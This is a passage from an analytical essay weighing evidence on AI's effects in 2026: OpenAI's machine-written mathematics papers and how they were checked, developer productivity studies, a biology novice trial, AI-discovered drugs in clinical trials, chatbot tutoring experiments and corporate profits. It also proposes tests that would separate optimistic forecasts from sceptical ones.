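The groups differed more in how they dealt with tests. In 2009 Negroponte ridiculed the idea of testing the laptops with control groups, saying that nobody would demand such a trial for electricity and that it was amazing anyone could doubt the benefits. Hinton's group entered a competition whose organisers kept the correct answers secret and scored every team the same way. An outsider would have learned more by asking each group what result would change its mind than by asking which novels its members had read.

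That lesson comes from only two cases, chosen after their outcomes were known. Testing a belief makes mistakes easier to notice, but willingness to be tested doesn't make the belief true. Neural network researchers tested their ideas for decades with mostly disappointing results.

The comparison also makes the neural network researchers' record look better than it should in one way. Negroponte's engineers built a cheap, sturdy laptop, and Peruvian children learned to use it, but the project failed because having a computer did not make the children better at mathematics. A high score on ImageNet or a fall in loss is an achievement like building the laptop. The claim that AI will cure diseases and end poverty is more like the claim that the children would learn more, and it has to be tested with the kind of trial that Cristia ran in Peru.

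## What capable AI has changed in science, medicine and work

If intelligence alone does not get things done, AI should speed up the thinking in a job, and the extra output should pile up at the next step. Researchers have looked for this pattern in fields ranging from mathematics, where thinking is nearly all of the work, to medicine, where most of the years spent developing a drug go to testing it in people.

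### Mathematics

AI has progressed very fast in mathematics, where Kelly's argument about slow experiments hardly applies because mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI to test AI systems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only one that no AI had solved before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

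The people who wrote those problems already knew the answers, but OpenAI has also used a model on open problems. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts, all written by the model, which it has not released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that an average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. One claims to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are spread out. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a human who did this would get an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

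Checking the proofs takes much longer. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch, a website that tracks errors in published research. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examined 38 of the 372 groups and reported that none of the manuscripts had yet been peer reviewed. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

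Some of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI says roughly 42% of the main results have one, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). The Economist found Lean code for only 127 papers, according to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026). The first figure counts results and the second counts papers, and several papers can belong to one result.

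The proof checker Lean can verify that a proof establishes a statement written in Lean, but not that the statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents Lean translations of 50 theorems from a leading journal. After the researchers reviewed the translations by hand, AI audits found mistakes in 11 of them, which the researchers then corrected.

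OpenAI had similar trouble with its best-known result, a September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize problem about the equations for fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper. In late October OpenAI also claimed a result on the Yang–Mills problem, which carries the same prize, but it gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, so nobody else can judge it yet.

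AI is also starting to speed up the checking of proofs. OpenAI says its model disproved one conjecture on 16 October and proved another on 18 October, and that a Lean version of each proof was ready the next day (Dir.bg, *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, 2026). People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the original conjecture, but that is much less work than reading hundreds of pages of proof.

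Understanding the proofs may be a more persistent bottleneck. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript is technically correct. But James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it would need serious rewriting before the field could learn much from it. Mathematicians had hoped that a solution would give them new tools for studying turbulence, but so far it has not.

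Even a correct theorem may be far from practical use. OpenAI's manuscript on matrix multiplication, an operation that takes up much of the computing in AI, is an example. The school method takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two square tables of numbers with *n* rows each. Mathematicians had proved that an exponent of about 2.37 is possible, and the manuscript lowers this to 2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows, that would cut the steps to about a third, if nothing else changed. But these exponents leave out constant factors, which can be enormous, and Xie notes that the proof doesn't supply a method of multiplying. A commentator quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) knew of no case where the result would save time in practice.

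Xie did find a use for one of the other proofs within mathematics. He took a lemma, or intermediate result, from a manuscript about simple logic circuits and says he has extended its conclusion to more complicated ones. His proof is to appear in a separate paper. If more mathematicians build on the manuscripts in this way, the manuscripts will have sped up mathematics as a whole and not just the production of proofs.

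### Software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are packages of code changes submitted for approval. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers think its results are better than a typical firm should expect.

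The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Part of the increase came from changes that affected all developers, whether or not they used AI. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI increased pull requests by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically conclusive. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

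The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to read, and the company handed much of the reviewing to software.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in a typical pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
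| Share that received a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern, since writing code got faster and reviewing it became the bottleneck. But an optimist could cite the same company, because it got past the bottleneck and the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues could not measure what the extra code achieved, and reviewers who approve changes without comment may be missing faults that will appear later. The gain was also larger in newer code. Developers who adopted AI submitted 44% more pull requests in parts of the product begun since 2022, compared with 12% more in older parts, where the increase may have been due to chance.

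In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to compare AI's effects on coding and on software releases. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with agents that work interactively and 180% with agents that work alone. But developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan. App stores received more new apps, but people did not download or use more apps in total. Better programming tools can't do much to change that, because users have limited time.

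Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. It is zero when each input is useless without the other, as with left and right shoes, and it is high when either will do. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 for AI and human effort, which is low. Suppose that output *Y* depends equally on AI effort *A* and human effort *H* (the equal weights are invented):

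Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. When *A* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. If *A* rises by 180% to 2.8 and people do no more than before, output rises by only 24%, and even an unlimited amount of AI would raise it by only 26%.

The 0.25 reflects how people and the tools of the time divided the work, so this more general version of the bottleneck arithmetic is less discouraging for optimists than it first appears. If AI takes over a step from people, as it took over much of the reviewing at He's company, that step stops holding back the rest. Demirer and colleagues' figures describe the bottlenecks that remain when people still test the software and decide what to release.

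### The biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could help someone misuse biology. Their trial also tests how much AI advice helps people do physical experiments. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Neither group was taught how to use the equipment.

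Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The intermediate results were more favourable to AI. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and got further in 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

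The AI models were good at explaining routine procedures but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials when participants had to assemble a piece of DNA. Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource. This makes sense because the work depends on manual skill, which people learn more easily by watching than by reading.

These results count against the idea that good answers are enough, but the participants used models from the middle of 2025, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes about DNA. The trial is also weak evidence about Amodei's virtual biologist, which would direct trained staff or robots. An experienced technician might need only a better idea of which experiment to do, whereas a beginner still lacks experience, however good the advice.

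### Who made the discovery?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. Amodei's forecast for biology depends on discoveries of this kind, so it would be important if an AI had made one by itself. But a group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

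Both accounts could be true. An AI can make a real contribution by noticing something important in other people's data. But if the Copenhagen group had already done the experiments, Claude helped with the last step of the discovery, after the slow part was over. It would be more impressive if an AI proposed the system from published work alone and a laboratory then confirmed it.

OpenAI had a milder dispute of this kind over *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results it announced in August. It first said that nobody had made progress on the main problems for at least a decade. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This doesn't make the results worthless, since people also build on one another's ideas, but an estimate of how much AI adds should exclude what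 people had already done.

### Drugs in human trials

Drug companies have used AI to design molecules for about a decade, and some of those molecules have now reached patients. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Madura Jayatunga and colleagues tallied the trial results of such drugs through 2023. The table compares these results with the averages that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, calculated for all drugs in trials between 2011 and 2020.

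| Stage | Average length | All drugs that pass | AI-discovered drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I (mainly whether it is safe) | 2.3 years | 52% | 80–90% |
| Phase II (first test of whether it works) | 3.6 years | 29% | about 40% |
| Phase III (large comparison with other treatments or a placebo) | 3.3 years | 58% | too few to say |
| Regulator's decision | 1.3 years | 91% | too few to say |

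AI seems to produce molecules that are safer and behave better in the body, which is largely a matter of chemistry. Success in Phase II depends on whether the company was right about what causes the disease. Only ten AI-discovered drugs had completed Phase II, so the 40% success rate could easily be luck, and Jayatunga and colleagues considered it similar to the industry's usual rate. Kelly would say the facts are missing here. Jayatunga and colleagues also counted every drug whose makers said AI had discovered it, and young companies may have chosen easier diseases first.

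If 85% of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase I and success rates in later phases stayed at the historical average, about 13 in 100 drugs that enter trials would reach patients, instead of eight. That would be a large gain for medicine, but drugs would still take an average of ten and a half years to get from the first trial to approval.

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the drug that best fits the optimists' hopes. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico used AI both to identify the protein to target and to design the molecule. In 2025 Insilico and its partners published a trial in *Nature Medicine* that randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out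 20 millilitres less.

That is encouraging in a disease that normally only gets worse. But each group had only about 18 patients, the trial mainly tested safety, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps anyone live longer. Insilico has said that going from choosing the protein to choosing the molecule took about 18 months. It first gave the drug to people in November 2021, so the early human trials took about twice as long as the design, and the largest trials are still to come.

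Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has got further in trials. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with software from Schrödinger, which combines physical simulations with machine learning, so some people hesitate to call it AI-designed. In December 2025 its owner, the Japanese company Takeda, announced success in two Phase III trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. After 16 weeks, more than half of those on the drug had at least a 90% improvement, and about 30% had completely clear skin. Takeda said it would apply for approval next.

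An approved drug already treated psoriasis by acting on the same protein, so Takeda took a smaller biological risk than Insilico. Zasocitinib shows that computers can help chemists make a better molecule for a target they understand. The cures Amodei describes would need many more drugs like rentosertib, for which AI also has to find the target.

### Tutoring in Nigeria

The claim that AI will reduce poverty has had less testing, and education is one of the few areas with good trials. In 2024 a World Bank team ran an after-school programme for secondary pupils in Edo State, Nigeria, choosing participants at random from those interested. For six weeks the pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, while teachers supervised. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by Martín De Simone and colleagues, reports that English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations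 relative to interested pupils who were not chosen, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

The team's test also covered computer skills and knowledge of AI. The gain on the whole test was 0.31 standard deviations, which De Simone and colleagues equate with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. The equivalent in years sounds large partly because pupils in struggling schools learn little in an ordinary year.

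This is a better result than the laptops produced in Peru, but it is hard to say how much of it came from AI. The pupils who missed out in the draw got no extra English lessons, so the comparison also includes the benefit of more time with a teacher in the room. A trial that gave both groups the same hours, one with a chatbot and one without, would separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the extra time. The gains in reasoning in Peru did not last, and nobody yet knows whether six weeks with a chatbot improves exam results, let alone income.

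A later British trial did compare AI with human tutors. In 2025, Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi tested a tutoring model on 165 pupils in five schools, with human tutors checking its messages before pupils saw them. Pupils tutored by the model solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, while those with only a human tutor solved 60.7%. The trial was small, and one of its organisers had made the model. But the tutors approved about three-quarters of the messages with little or no change, so one tutor using the model could perhaps help many more children.

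AI's effect on learning depends heavily on the tool's design. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave almost a thousand Turkish pupils an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that gives hints instead of answers, or no AI at all. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. The chatbot that gave hints largely avoided this harm. Finishing more exercises evidently doesn't always mean that pupils learn more, just as an increase in the code programmers write doesn't always lead people to use more software.

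A 2025 analysis of 51 studies reported that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on pupils' performance, but its publisher, Springer Nature, retracted it over concerns about its reliability, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. The retraction doesn't show that ChatGPT has no effect, but it makes the few randomised trials more important.

### Use and profit in firms

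*The state of AI in 2026*, an August survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

Firms may be using AI more without profiting more because, like the first electric factories, they have not yet reorganised. Another possibility is that gains are growing in ways the 37% doesn't capture. It is a share of firms, so it would not change if one firm's gain grew from 1% of profit to 10%. Competition may also lead firms to pass the benefits on to customers as lower prices, which would make people better off without making firms more profitable. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and relies on managers' own estimates, so its figure may, if anything, be too high.

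### What would tell the two sides apart

Flat profits in 2026 are consistent with both views, so they don't favour either side. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will take decades to change organisations, so they would have predicted flat profits. Amodei could have predicted them too, because he expects bottlenecks to be heavy at first and to loosen later.

Optimists expect a slow start, a pattern that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major new technology first spends time and money on training and new ways of working. These costs appear in its accounts at once but the benefits come later, so measured productivity may stay flat or fall before it rises. The theory fits the history of electricity and computers, but it can also be used to excuse a useless technology, which would look the same in its early years.

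The results from He's company give some support to the hopeful reading. Developers who had used AI for three months submitted about 1.5 times as many pull requests as before, and those who had used it for nine months almost twice as many. If the J-curve is the right explanation, a repeat of Demirer and colleagues' research in 2028 should find that releases have begun to catch up with coding, and that the gains have reached old software as well as new. If coding activity has doubled again by then and releases are still up by only 30%, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation will look much more plausible.

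Start-ups, which Amodei expects to overcome slow adoption, would provide another test. The surveys so far mostly cover established companies. If new insurers or software companies with a tenth of the usual staff have taken a large share of their markets by the end of the decade, slow adoption by established companies will have delayed the change by only a few years.

Medicine offers the clearest test because Amodei's essay of September 2026 dates the cures to between 2031 and 2036. At the average pace of the last decade, a drug that enters its first human trial in January 2027 would win approval in the middle of 2037, after his period ends. Better molecules alone therefore can't make his forecast come true. Unless most of the cures are already in trials, which nobody claims, trials have to become much shorter. If he is right, by about 2030 AI-discovered drugs should be passing Phase II far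 more often than 40% of the time, over dozens of drugs rather than ten, and the best of them should be getting from first trial to approval in two or three years.
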